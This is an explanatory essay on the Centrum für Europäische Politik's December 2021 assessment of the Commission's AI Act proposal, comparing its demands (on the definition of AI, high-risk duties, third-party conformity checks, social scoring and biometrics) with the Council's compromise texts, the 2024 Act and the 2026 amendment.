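# The Centrum für Europäische Politik's analysis of the 2021 EU AI Act proposal

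## The institute, the proposal and the published analysis

The Centrum für Europäische Politik (cep) is a market-liberal think tank in Freiburg that assesses planned EU laws. In December 2021 it published cepAnalyse 27/2021, an assessment of the European Commission's draft for an Artificial Intelligence Act, COM(2021) 206 (the 2021 proposal). The economist Matthias Kullas and the lawyer Lukas Harta wrote it before the European Parliament or the member states' governments had settled on a position.

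The Commission presented the 2021 proposal on 21 April 2021. Parliament and Council signed the final law, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 (the 2024 Act), on 13 June 2024, and on 8 July 2026 they signed the "Digital Omnibus on AI" (the 2026 amendment), which amended it. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, an overview by the law firm Cooley. Among other things, it postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, so the part of the law on which Kullas and Harta had most to say does not yet apply. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, gives the new starting dates as 2 December 2027 for one group of these systems and 2028 for the rest.

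### cep and its method

The institute belongs to the Stiftung Ordnungspolitik, a non-profit foundation. In a self-description from October 2020, cep said it had 24 staff, with equal numbers of economists and lawyers among its experts, and two young sister institutes in Paris and Rome. Its trustees included the former EU commissioners Frits Bolkestein and Günther Oettinger. Oettinger had once held the digital portfolio. The institute calls itself independent of vested interests and neutral between parties, but in the same text it commits itself to the economic aims of free competition, a completed internal market and "Minimising regulation and bureaucracy in the EU".

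The Centrum für Europäische Politik (cep) draws on ordoliberalism, a German school of economic thought that grew up in Freiburg in the 1930s around the economist Walter Eucken and the jurist Franz Böhm. Ordoliberals want a strong state that sets and enforces general rules of competition but does not steer the economy from day to day. cep evaluates EU proposals before Parliament and Council adopt them, and its website names "modern, liberal, market-based ordoeconomics" as the basis for these evaluations. A reader who knows this can guess part of its verdict on AI. An ordoliberal will be suspicious of a special law for one technology but not of a rule against the abuse of private power, since the school has always worried about powerful firms as well as powerful governments.

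The institute also grades proposals with a traffic light for readers in a hurry, and regards the light as its trademark. cep's *Our traffic lights system* sets out a five-step scale in green, yellow and red. At the first and best step, legislators can put the plan into effect unchanged. At the second, they can do so with the changes cep describes. The third step calls for a revision and makes those changes a condition. At the fourth, the plan is "very questionable" and should go ahead, if at all, only with the changes. At the fifth, it should not go ahead in any case. Because three of the five steps depend on a list of changes, readers need the accompanying text to interpret the colour.

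### The 2021 proposal

The European Commission wanted to strengthen the single market with one set of rules and to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. In its questions and answers on the law, it argues that differing national measures could fragment that market. *EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, an overview on Stanford Law School's website, describes the law as a "product safety framework" built around four risk categories. EU law already regulates lifts and toys in much the same way, with heavier duties for more dangerous goods.

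The strictest category is banned uses of AI. For example, a public authority may not use AI to rate people's trustworthiness from their social behaviour or personal characteristics (social scoring) if the rating leads to them being treated disproportionately badly or put at a disadvantage in an unrelated setting.

High-risk AI systems are legal but must meet strict requirements. Harta and Kullas (2021) explain in *Europäisches Gesetz über Künstliche Intelligenz* that a system can fall into this category in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, for which existing EU safety law requires an outside check, such as a medical device or a lift. Or it may serve a listed purpose in one of eight areas, including education, employment, policing and border control. Software that evaluates job applicants qualifies in the second way. Its data must be representative, free of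 errors and complete, a human must be able to stop it, and it must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the legal requirements, before it reaches the market.

Most of these duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A "user" in the 2021 proposal is a business or authority that uses such a system, not a person who uses AI privately. The 2024 Act calls users "deployers". In the Commission's example, the provider is the developer of a program that evaluates CVs, and the user is a bank that buys the program and uses it.

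The proposal imposes a duty to inform for some systems. People who deal with a chatbot, for example, must be told that it is a machine, unless this is obvious. Other systems, such as spam filters, carry no AI-specific duties, although the Commission and the member states are to encourage voluntary codes of conduct.

The duty to inform depends on what a system does, not on how dangerous it is, so a chatbot that interviews job applicants would be high-risk and would also have to tell them that it is an AI system. The German text of the analysis calls these duties *risikounabhängig* (independent of risk).

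Under the ordinary legislative procedure, a Commission proposal becomes law only if the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopt the same text. The Council can adopt it by a qualified majority of at least 55 percent of the member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Before ministers vote, national officials review the draft in a working party, and the government that holds the Council's rotating presidency writes compromise texts. Once adopted, a regulation, unlike a directive, applies in every member state without a national law to carry it out.

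### The analysis and its versions

The analysis exists in two German texts with the same title, a seven-page full analysis (the long version) and a two-page summary (the short version). They list the authors in opposite order. The English page, *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (Kullas and Harta, 2021), gives 14 December 2021 as the publication date. Gasparotti, Harta and Hoffmann (2020) had already analysed the Commission's White Paper on AI, a forerunner of the proposal, in *Weissbuch zur Künstlichen Intelligenz*.

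The long version has three parts. Part A summarises the proposal, citing the article number for nearly every statement, and fills more than half of the document. Part B sets out the legal and political context, including the stage the procedure has reached, which committees and ministries are in charge, how the Council votes and which treaty articles the Commission relies on. It is plainly meant for people who want to intervene, and names the members of Parliament responsible for the proposal, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache. Part C contains the judgements, with an economic assessment followed by a legal one. They take up only about two pages, and many consist of a demand and a sentence or two of reasons.

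In the short version, Kullas and Harta (2021), in *Europäisches Gesetz über Künstliche Intelligenz*, reduce their verdict to two points in favour and five against. They approve of the especially strict rules for high-risk systems, because these systems pose a greater danger, and of the duties to inform, because they make the population more willing to accept AI. Against the proposal they hold that:

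- the definition of AI systems is too wide and should cover only systems that learn and make decisions autonomously;
- the law must specify how providers can meet the requirements for high-risk systems;
- the rules on social scoring must bind private providers too;
- emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, which sorts people by traits such as sex, ethnic origin or political orientation, need stricter requirements than a mere duty to inform;
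- the regulation does not sufficiently protect the right to data protection.

The last point concerns only remote biometric identification by the police, which means identifying people at a distance from bodily features such as the face. The proposal restricts this when it happens live. Kullas and Harta object that it makes little difference to the person on camera if the identification follows 24 hours later. In a point not on the list, the summary also praises the proposal for binding foreign providers as well, so that European and non-European firms compete on equal terms.

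The institute argues for more protection in three of its five objections and for a narrower law only in the one about the definition. This is surprising, since it wants to minimise regulation. Part of the reason is probably that its argument on biometrics and social scoring comes from the legal half of the assessment and is based on fundamental rights rather than market efficiency.

The long version is more critical of the proposal. Harta and Kullas open part C by objecting to its premise. They argue that it puts AI systems at a disadvantage against other technologies, whereas regulation should be technology-neutral and address an effect or harm, not the technique that produces it. They also reject conformity assessments that providers carry out themselves, want independent third parties to carry out every assessment, and consider the maximum fines unreasonably high. The short version omits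 these three criticisms and several smaller ones, such as the warning against giving authorities easy access to source code and the wish for a stronger European Artificial Intelligence Board, the committee of national supervisors that the proposal would create.

The most important omission from the two-page summary is technology neutrality. Someone who reads only the summary will conclude that cep accepts a law aimed at AI and wants it improved. The full text shows that cep would have preferred a different kind of law, although most of the following two pages are about repairing this one. The missing criticisms also differ in their effect on companies. Lower fines would ease the burden on them, while compulsory outside checks would add to it, so the summary does not make cep look consistently milder or harsher than it was.

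The announcement on the English page is closer to the milder reading. It reports that cep sees the proposals "as largely positive", which is hard to reconcile with the opening of part C. It also quotes Kullas as praising "risk-dependent transparency obligations", the opposite of the German wording, which is correct because the duty to inform applies whatever the risk. Kullas and Harta call for a ban on social scoring by private providers on the English page, but in the long version they would permit it if the people concerned had received clear information and given effective consent.

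*Legge europea sull'intelligenza artificiale* (Kullas and Harta, 2021), an Italian summary, lists the same two points in favour but only four against, leaving out emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. That criticism still appears further down, so the omission is most likely an editorial slip rather than a change of mind. The summary also wrongly cites Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, where the German version cites Article 8 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects personal data. The German long version is the safest guide to the authors' position.

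### The question of influence

The Council had begun to rewrite the proposal before the analysis appeared. On 29 November 2021, fifteen days before cep's publication date, the Slovenian presidency sent the other governments a first, partial compromise text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). It drew on months of meetings and on written comments from 18 member states. Harta and Kullas do not mention it, and their timeline of the procedure lists nothing between an advisory committee's opinion of 22 September and the steps still to come. They may not have known of the text, which was marked "LIMITE", the Council's label for documents with restricted circulation.

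The presidency's text already included one of cep's five demands, extending the ban on social scoring to private actors, but without the exception for consent that Harta and Kullas wanted.

The Council presidency shared cep's concern about the definition of AI and partly addressed it. To exclude "more traditional software systems that are normally not considered as artificial intelligence", it required that a system work out how to reach its goals "by learning, reasoning or modelling". Kullas and Harta wanted the definition to depend on learning and autonomous decisions. Under the Council's wording, reasoning was enough, and the annexed list of techniques still included logic-based approaches and expert systems, so some of the older software that Kullas and Harta wanted to exclude could still have been covered.

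This text met none of the other three demands. The presidency had lacked the time to revise Articles 8 to 22, which contain most of the requirements for high-risk systems, so the clause requiring error-free and complete data remained unchanged. The text also left Article 52 unchanged, including its duty to inform people about emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. It moved away from cep's position on police use of live biometric identification. It slightly lengthened the list of permitted purposes to include threats to critical infrastructure, and it allowed others to operate such systems on behalf of the police.

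The published analysis cannot have caused changes that governments had already received two weeks before it appeared. It could have influenced changes made after December 2021, but no citation of it by a legislator, scholar or newspaper has come to light. That does not prove that nobody used it, since cep counts informing and advising decision-makers among its tasks, and such conversations rarely leave a public trace. Still, where a demand from the analysis later appears in the 2024 Act, the match shows agreement, not influence. The clearest example is social scoring. A reader who compared only the 2021 proposal, the December analysis and the 2024 Act could easily credit cep with extending the rules to private actors, but the Slovenian presidency had drafted that change before the analysis came out.

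## The scope of the law: EU powers, the definition of AI and the high-risk list

### EU powers and what they leave to the member states

The EU may legislate only where its treaties give it the power. The Commission based the 2021 proposal on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows common rules for the internal market, and Article 16, which covers data protection. Kullas and Harta consider this double basis correct. In their view Article 114 supports most of the proposal but not the rules on live biometric identification by the police, which need Article 16.

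Ebers, Hoch and colleagues (2021), members of the Berlin-based Robotics and AI Law Society, are less sure. In *The European Commission’s Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act*, they cite the Tobacco Advertising case law of the EU's Court of Justice and ask how banning certain systems in public authorities removes barriers to trade. They also doubt Article 16 as a legal basis, because the bans mainly protect democratic values and fundamental rights other than data protection.

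cep knew this case law. In their analysis of the White Paper, Gasparotti and colleagues cited the Tobacco Advertising judgment and concluded that Article 114 could in principle support an AI law if diverging national rules were likely to obstruct trade and the law aimed to prevent this. The argument works well for a recruitment program on sale in several countries. It works badly for a scoring system that a city builds for its own use. Parliament and Council nevertheless kept both articles as the basis of the 2024 Act.

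Under the principle of subsidiarity, the EU acts only where member states cannot achieve the aim well enough alone. Kullas and Harta assess this point in one word, "Unproblematisch" ("unproblematic"). In 2020, Gasparotti and colleagues had justified EU action on the grounds that national initiatives could not sufficiently strengthen trust in AI across the EU or create a competitive European AI industry. That is a fair reason for the EU to act, but it leaves open what member states may still do afterwards.

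In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) saw a serious danger in full harmonisation, under which member states must accept products that comply with the EU law and may not add stricter rules in the field it covers. The 2021 proposal covered all AI systems but imposed most of its duties only on high-risk ones. A government that wanted to limit the carbon footprint of ordinary AI software would therefore have had to rely on narrow treaty exceptions and ask the Commission for approval, even though the proposal set no requirements for that software.

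Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found the position on national rules about the *use* of AI less clear. They feared that France might have to set aside its transparency rules for algorithms in public administration. The Court of Justice had left room for national rules in an earlier case on tobacco packaging, but the directive in that case expressly harmonised only "certain aspects" of packaging, and the AI proposal had no such wording. Ebers and colleagues thought the proposal did not settle whether a member state could, for example, ban social scoring by private companies.

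Kullas and Harta do not discuss any of this. Perhaps their institute, which wants a completed internal market, welcomes the loss of national rules. The problem is still relevant to their criticism of the definition of AI, because the wider the definition, the more software national parliaments lose the power to regulate. Article 2(11) of the 2024 Act solves a small part of the problem by letting member states keep or adopt rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers.

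### Technology neutrality

Kullas and Harta's most basic objection is that the proposed law is not technology-neutral. They think it favours established technologies in particular. For example, they see no reason to ban social scoring only when an AI system does it. They conclude that the EU should instead ban decisions by machines that considerably affect the rights of a person or company and that no human can correct, for instance because their logic is too complex for a human to check.

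The example is a good one because someone who loses a benefit over a low score is no better off if a clerk calculated the score from a table of points. Ebers and colleagues likewise think it makes little difference to citizens whether a banned practice relies on machine learning or fixed logic.

However, cep's replacement rule does not fit the example. If a city deducts points for unpaid fines and late library books, publishes the table and lets an official correct mistakes, cep's rule would allow the scheme because a human can check and change every result. The rule is also not entirely neutral, because it applies to machines but not to an official whose decisions nobody can challenge. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already contains a similar rule. It restricts decisions that a computer takes alone, whatever technique it uses, if they have legal or similarly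 significant effects on a person. cep's version would extend protection to companies.

The principle itself can also be disputed. Ebers and colleagues note that the strict duties for high-risk systems respond to features of machine learning such as opacity, dependence on data and autonomous behaviour. If these features cause the harm, a law that addresses them is not arbitrary. Kullas and Harta nearly accept this when they name complexity as a reason why humans cannot correct a machine.

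Kullas and Harta cite the White Paper analysis for support, but it only partly supports them. In it, Gasparotti and colleagues wanted the form of human oversight to depend on the individual case. If an AI application carries a risk of death, a human should have to approve its result before it takes effect, while for other applications a later check could be enough. They also warned that constant oversight would reduce the benefit of automating tedious work. They did not propose a general ban on decisions that humans cannot correct, and they did not object to a law specifically about AI. They called the Commission's approach appropriate overall and said that any future law must define AI. The demand for technology neutrality was therefore new in 2021, and Kullas and Harta do not explain the change.

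### The definition of AI

Under Article 3(1) of the 2021 proposal, software had to meet two conditions to count as an AI system. It had to pursue goals set by humans and produce results, such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions, that influence its surroundings. Its developers also had to have used at least one technique from a list in Annex I. The list contained:

- machine learning;
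- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as programs that draw conclusions from stored facts and rules;
- statistical approaches and methods of estimation, search and optimisation.

Most software produces a result that influences something, so whether a program counted as AI depended almost entirely on the list of techniques, which was long. Ebers and colleagues thought the definition covered almost every computer program. Kullas and Harta want to use a criterion of autonomous learning and decision-making to exclude the many logic-based applications that have been in use for years and that they do not consider "intelligent".

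A bank might, for example, use a program that rejects everyone who earns less than 1,500 euros a month or has missed two payments in a year. An employee wrote this rule, and the program only applies it. The 2021 proposal probably covered such a program as a logic-based approach, but cep's criterion excludes it. By contrast, a model that adjusts itself after every repaid or defaulted loan and approves applications on its own clearly meets the criterion.

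A model that the bank trains on ten years of loans and then freezes is a difficult case, because it applies what it has learned but learns nothing more. If a system had to learn while in use to count as AI, banks could escape the law by freezing their models, and applicants would face the same opaque scores as before. Kullas and Harta probably did not intend such a requirement. Elsewhere in the long version they distinguish high-risk AI systems that no longer change once they are on the market from those that continue to learn, and ask for stricter rules for the latter. They evidently regard a frozen model as an AI system, so learning during development must be enough.

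The word "decisions" causes more trouble. If the model only produces a score and an employee formally approves the loan, it is doubtful whether the model decides anything. A definition limited to decisions would therefore encourage banks to have employees formally approve every loan to escape the law. The 2021 proposal avoided this problem by including predictions and recommendations.

Supporters of a broad definition can also argue that it does little harm, because meeting the definition does not automatically trigger any duties. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius would reply that it still blocks national rules. Ebers and colleagues suggest a more convincing compromise. They consider a broad definition justifiable for the bans, where the technique makes no difference to the victim, but too wide for the high-risk duties, which the Commission designed with machine learning in mind.

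This compromise also shows a conflict between two of cep's demands, because a law that covers fewer techniques is less neutral between techniques. If only learning systems count as AI, the city that scores its citizens with a table of points can continue to do so. cep's position is consistent only as a second-best solution. It would prefer a neutral law, but if the EU insists on a law for AI, the law should cover only what is special about AI.

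Parliament and Council dropped the list of techniques. Article 3(1) of the 2024 Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with varying levels of autonomy, may adapt after deployment and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Recital 12, part of the law's explanatory introduction, excludes systems that only carry out rules written by humans. The Commission approved guidelines on this definition, which do not bind the courts, in February 2025 and formally adopted them in July.

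The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) partly meet cep's objection. The hand-written lending rule no longer counts as AI, and neither do ordinary spreadsheets, database filters or sales dashboards. The guidelines require autonomy, but in a much weaker sense than cep's. A program is autonomous enough if it produces a recommendation by itself after a human has typed in the data. Learning after deployment is optional, so the frozen model counts as AI.

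The guidelines also include expert systems, such as early medical diagnosis programs that draw conclusions from knowledge doctors supplied. These are typical of the old logic-based software that Kullas and Harta wanted to exclude. The boundary between included and excluded software is thin, since the Commission counts search methods among AI techniques but excludes a chess program that searches through possible moves and rates positions by fixed rules.

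Lenders also cannot be sure whether the definition covers some of their credit-scoring systems. In a passage on mathematical optimisation, the Commission mentions linear and logistic regression, two statistical methods, as falling outside the definition. It treats long use as a sign that a system performs only basic data processing, which is close to cep's point about old software. But banks have long used logistic regression to score borrowers, and credit scoring is on the high-risk list. A bank that relied on this passage to avoid the law would take a considerable risk.

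### Which systems are high-risk

The product route covers AI in goods such as lifts and medical devices. A system is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the 2021 proposal. The table gives examples from each of Annex III's eight areas, taken from Kullas and Harta's summary.

| Area | Example of a listed use |
|---|---|
| Biometric identification and categorisation | Identifying people at a distance |
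| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic or in water, gas, heat and electricity supply |
| Education | Deciding on admission, grading pupils |
| Employment | Evaluating applicants in job interviews |
| Essential private and public services | Checking creditworthiness |
| Law enforcement | Predicting whether someone will reoffend |
| Migration, asylum and border control | Checking whether documents are genuine |
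| Justice and democratic processes | Helping judges to establish facts and interpret and apply the law |

Not every system used in these areas is high-risk. For example, a program that grades pupils is high-risk, but one that draws up the school timetable is not.

The Commission had planned a vaguer definition of high-risk AI in its White Paper of February 2020. An application would be high-risk if it belonged to a sector with significant risks, such as health care, and its use there was likely to create significant risks, for instance through legal effects on a person. Recruitment and remote biometric identification would be high-risk in every sector.

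Gasparotti and colleagues welcomed the risk-based approach, chiefly on grounds of cost. They feared that strict requirements for all AI would put European start-ups at a disadvantage against American ones, which can grow quickly at home and need to meet EU rules only when they enter the EU market. But they found the term "high-risk" too unclear to provide legal certainty. In their view, not every legal effect should make an application high-risk, and the White Paper did not explain when a risk was "significant" or who would decide.

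The list in the 2021 proposal removed much of this uncertainty, and Kullas and Harta do not repeat the objection. They approve of limiting the strict rules to specific uses in eight areas because many AI systems serve both risky and harmless purposes. A company that sorts customer complaints with a text-analysis program does not have to bear the costs of the strict rules just because another company uses the same program to assess job applicants.

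However, a fixed list can leave out high-risk uses. Ebers and colleagues noted that the list omitted AI for setting insurance premiums, for housing and for predicting where crimes will happen. The 2024 Act added life and health insurance. A list can also include too much, since a trivial tool may serve a listed purpose.

Article 6(3) of the 2024 Act therefore allows some systems on the list to avoid the high-risk class if they pose no significant risk of harm. This applies to a system that:

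- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work that a human has already completed;
- detects patterns or deviations in earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews it;
- only prepares for an assessment.

A system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates personal aspects such as their work performance or financial situation, always remains high-risk. Software that only converts CVs into a uniform format could therefore qualify for the exemption, but a program that ranks applicants could not, nor could the bank's credit model.

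These exemptions reduce costs, as cep wanted, but they also bring back the word "significant", which cep had found too vague in 2020. The Act now specifies that the provider makes the first assessment and must document it, and that the authorities can check it later. Providers have an interest in concluding that their systems are harmless.

The 2026 amendment left Article 6(3) unchanged but narrowed the product route. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains in its recitals that the old definition of a "safety component" was unclear and could make too many systems high-risk. The new text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes AI that only assists users, optimises performance or adds convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, software that stops lift doors from closing on a passenger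 would remain high-risk, but software that sends the lift to the busiest floor normally would not.

The legislators also moved machinery to a part of Annex I to which only a few articles of the AI law apply directly. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that they wanted to avoid overlaps with the separate machinery regulation. This reduces duplication but makes the AI law less uniform across sectors.

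### Foreign providers and changes by the Commission

The 2021 proposal covered foreign providers that sell AI systems in the EU, as well as providers and users abroad if the systems' results are used in the EU. A bank in Frankfurt could not avoid the rules by having a company overseas run its credit model and send back the scores. Kullas and Harta approve of this because it prevents evasion.

But the equal terms of competition that cep praised exist only within the EU market. Whatever the rules on foreign providers, the American start-up in the White Paper analysis can still grow at home before it has to comply, while a European one usually cannot.

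Ebers and colleagues also welcomed the broad reach, but asked the legislators to make clear that what matters is where the user is, not where the computer is, since companies can easily move computing abroad. They also noticed that the proposal would let a company develop a dangerous system in the EU for use only in other countries. They found this ethically troubling but legally defensible, because such a system hardly affects the internal market. The 2024 Act still covers foreign providers, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that this includes foreign providers of general-purpose AI models.

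The proposal also let the Commission change the law's scope over time by amending the list of AI techniques and adding high-risk uses within the eight areas. It would do so by delegated act, which changes non-essential parts of a law without a new legislative procedure. Kullas and Harta call these powers far-reaching but lawful under Article 290 of the treaty. They note that a new use must pose a risk equal to those already listed and that the proposal sets criteria for the comparison. They also fear the ordinary procedure would be too slow for AI, a reasonable concern given that the law itself took more than three years.

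Their argument is much stronger for the high-risk uses than for the list of techniques. The Commission could update the list of techniques to reflect market and technical developments without comparing any risks. Since cep already found the definition too wide, it is odd that it was content to let the Commission widen it further. The problem disappeared when Parliament and Council removed the list of techniques. Ebers and colleagues wanted the Commission to be able to add whole new areas to the high-risk list, but thought that a similar power over the bans would go too far.

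The 2026 amendment requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 specifying where certain requirements for AI in products can be limited because other EU safety law already offers equal or better protection.

### General-purpose models

The December 2021 analysis does not discuss general-purpose AI models such as GPT-3, the text generator OpenAI released in 2020. The omission matters because the high-risk list classifies systems by their purpose, and a general-purpose model can serve many purposes.

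Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had already raised this difficulty earlier in 2021, when they asked who the provider is if someone uses GPT-3 to write posts for Twitter. They warned that companies which adapt such a model through an online interface could become responsible for a conformity assessment they lack the expertise to carry out. The Slovenian presidency's compromise text of November 2021 also contained an article on general-purpose systems.

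cep took up the subject after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In January 2023, Küsters (2023), in *ChatGPT erfordert mehr digitale Mündigkeit*, welcomed plans to bring general-purpose AI under the new law. Leaving it out, he argued, would shift legal responsibility from the developers to the users and place a heavy burden on small European companies and start-ups. Concern for start-ups had led Gasparotti and colleagues to favour limits on regulation in 2020. Three years later the same concern led Küsters to favour regulating the companies that supply them.

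Küsters proposed a framework of transparency, competition, fair access, standards for model output, and protection of intellectual property and personal data. He did not want detailed regulation or a ban. He also reported that legal scholars saw a practical problem with the Council's version, which would have applied all high-risk duties to generative models used for high-risk purposes. They thought it impossible to set up a risk management system for every conceivable use of such a model.

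The 2024 Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models. Under the Act, a company that turns someone else's system into a high-risk one also becomes its provider. The 2026 amendment then requires the original provider to supply the technical documentation, information about known limitations and technical access that the new provider needs to comply. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A small company that makes the system high-risk anyway has the provider's duties but no right to the original provider's help.

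## Duties on high-risk systems: feasibility, independent checks and fines

Kullas and Harta support strict duties for high-risk systems, but they think providers cannot fulfil some duties in the 2021 proposal and cannot tell what other duties require. They also do not trust providers to check their own compliance.

### Complete and error-free data

Article 10(3) of the 2021 proposal required the data used to train and test a high-risk system to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Kullas and Harta consider it impossible to guarantee that data are error-free or complete. Their example is a system trained on a company's staff records, which are never complete because the company keeps hiring people.

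The example is weaker than the conclusion. Recital 44 of the proposal explained that data should be sufficiently complete "in view of the intended purpose of the system". A program that suggests training courses needs files that cover the kinds of employees it will deal with, but not the file of someone who joins next month. Errors would have made a better example, because some of 50,000 old performance reviews will contain a wrong date or a manager's unfair judgement, and nobody can find them all. A cautious provider also could not have relied on recital 44, because a recital only helps to interpret an article and cannot override it, and Article 10(3) itself did not limit completeness to what the intended purpose requires.

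DIGITALEUROPE (2021), a digital industry trade association, had made the same objection in August 2021. It added that developers sometimes need faulty data to make a system robust. For instance, a speech recognition program trained only on clean studio recordings will probably do badly in a noisy emergency call centre.

Parliament and the Council accepted this point in Article 10(3) of the 2024 Act, which requires data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete in view of the intended purpose. This wording makes the duty achievable but does not specify how much checking a start-up with five employees has to do.

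Kullas and Harta do not mention a harder problem with representative data. A provider can hardly test whether a recruitment program treats ethnic groups equally without knowing the applicants' ethnic origin, and data protection law generally forbids processing such information. The 2024 Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use it in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendment extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems, under the same safeguards.

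### Accuracy, transparency and the role of standards

The 2021 proposal also required high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and transparent enough for users to interpret the results. Kullas and Harta object that even providers often do not know how their systems reach a result. The proposal also did not make clear whether a bank whose credit model gives an applicant 412 points would need to know the main reasons for the score, how often such scores are wrong, or both. Kullas and Harta therefore want the law to specify these requirements, for example through standards.

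EU product law has a well-tried tool for this, the harmonised standard, which translates a general legal requirement into concrete technical steps. European standards organisations draw up these standards at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to a standard, authorities presume that a product which follows it meets the matching requirement. A company may use another method but must then show that it meets the requirement.

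The European Commission had planned to use harmonised standards from the start. In its *Explanatory Memorandum* to the proposal, it expected them to make the requirements workable and keep costs down. But it also wanted to let providers find their own solutions based on general engineering or scientific knowledge, and saw this freedom as an advantage in a fast-moving field. cep agreed with the Commission on using standards but disagreed about whether the duties would be clear enough without them.

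DIGITALEUROPE doubted that standards could do everything the Commission expected. It argued that engineers can usually measure risks to health and safety, but that risks to fundamental rights are more subjective and depend on the particular use. This is also a serious problem for cep's demand. A standard can specify how to measure the error rate of a program that grades exams, but how many pupils may receive a wrong grade is a political question. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had warned in 2021 that the law would leave such choices to private standards organisations.

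### Risk management after the sale

Article 9 of the proposal required providers to identify a system's risks throughout its life. Kullas and Harta object that providers need information, especially data, that only users have, both to do this and to keep the technical documentation up to date. They also consider lifelong risk management unnecessary for systems that no longer change after the sale, and want lighter rules for these than for systems that keep learning in use.

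The first objection is largely right, although Kullas and Harta overlook that Article 29 of the proposal already required users to monitor high-risk systems and report risks and serious incidents to the provider, but not to pass on ordinary performance data. The 2024 Act goes further in Article 26(5) of the adopted text published by the Council of the European Union, which requires deployers to inform providers, where relevant, to support the provider's monitoring after the sale. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if they control them. But police forces do not have to share sensitive operational data, so the provider of a program that predicts reoffending may still know little about how it performs.

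The second objection is less convincing, because a system can become dangerous without changing. If a bank trains a credit model during ten years of low interest rates and then freezes it, the model may misjudge thousands of borrowers when rates rise. Systems that keep learning do carry an extra risk, since their own mistakes can become new training data, but Article 15 of the 2021 proposal already required providers to take measures against such feedback loops.

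The 2024 Act's rules on repeat checks also treat changing systems differently. A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment unless the provider determined and documented the change in advance, according to VDE, a German technology association. A model that learns in unforeseen ways may therefore need a second assessment, while the frozen credit model does not. Kullas and Harta wanted a similar distinction, but this one applies to the assessment, and providers of both kinds of model must still manage risks throughout the model's life.

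### Who checks the systems

A notified body is an independent organisation that a state has designated to carry out conformity assessments. Article 43 of the 2021 proposal gave these bodies only part of the work:

- For AI in products such as lifts and medical devices, the outside body that already had to check the product would check the AI as well.
- For remote biometric identification, providers could assess their own systems if they followed harmonised standards. Otherwise they needed a notified body.
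- For all other listed uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and grading, providers would assess their systems themselves.

Kullas and Harta call self-assessment misguided ("verfehlt"). They want independent third parties to carry out every assessment, to reduce the risk of superficial checks. DIGITALEUROPE, by contrast, argued that EU product law generally works without outside checks and that authorities need to step in only when problems arise.

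cep's reasoning is sound as far as it goes. A company that has spent two years on a recruitment program has every reason to find it compliant, and a rejected applicant will rarely notice a fault. With a defective lift, the damage is visible and customers complain. The uses that the proposal left to self-assessment are therefore often those in which the market is least likely to expose a careless check.

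Outside checks are not always thorough either, because the provider normally chooses and pays the notified body. One such body, TÜV Rheinland, audited the quality system of the French company PIP, which still sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone until 2010.

The European Commission defended self-assessment mainly because expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop and notified bodies would need time to build capacity. The Commission wanted to compensate with strict supervision after the sale and a public database of high-risk systems. DIGITALEUROPE pointed out that the notified bodies for medical devices already lacked resources. If the EU had required outside checks for every high-risk system from the start, many providers would probably have had to wait for an assessor, and large companies could have withstood the delay more easily than start-ups. Kullas and Harta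 do not discuss this problem. They could have proposed phasing in outside checks, starting with the most harmful uses.

The Centrum für Europäische Politik does not estimate the cost of outside checks or any other duty. The Commission expected an average high-risk system to cost about €170,000 by 2025, and estimated that meeting the requirements would cost the provider €6,000 to €7,000. Verification could add €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to between 5 and 9 percent of the system's price. Users would pay another €5,000 to €8,000 a year for human oversight. Inside Global Tech's *European Commission proposes new artificial intelligence regulation* (2021) put the total burden at around 10 percent of a system's value, which is plausible if it includes one year of oversight.

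These figures suggest that verification would be affordable for an average system, but they don't include a separate price for an outside check. They are also averages. If the provider of a €20,000 program had to pay the same €9,000 to €14,500, complying with the law would cost about half the program's price or more. DIGITALEUROPE expected "extremely high" costs but gave no figure. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's quality-control body, initially rejected the impact assessment behind the proposal and approved it only after substantial revision.

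The 2024 Act kept self-assessment. Under *Article 43*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers of biometric systems may choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body only if they follow harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute, called common specifications. For the other listed uses, providers still assess their own systems, although the Commission may extend outside checks by delegated act.

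Without standards, providers of biometric systems must go to a notified body, which then has to judge the systems' accuracy and robustness without a standard. The outside checks cep wants therefore depend on the standards it also wants.

The 2026 amendment moves further from cep's position on products. If other EU safety law lets a manufacturer avoid an outside check by following harmonised standards, it keeps this option even when the product contains high-risk AI, provided it also applies standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. The amendment makes the check more independent for some other systems. Where the Commission's AI Office supervises a system that needs an outside assessment, the Commission appoints the notified body and the provider only pays.

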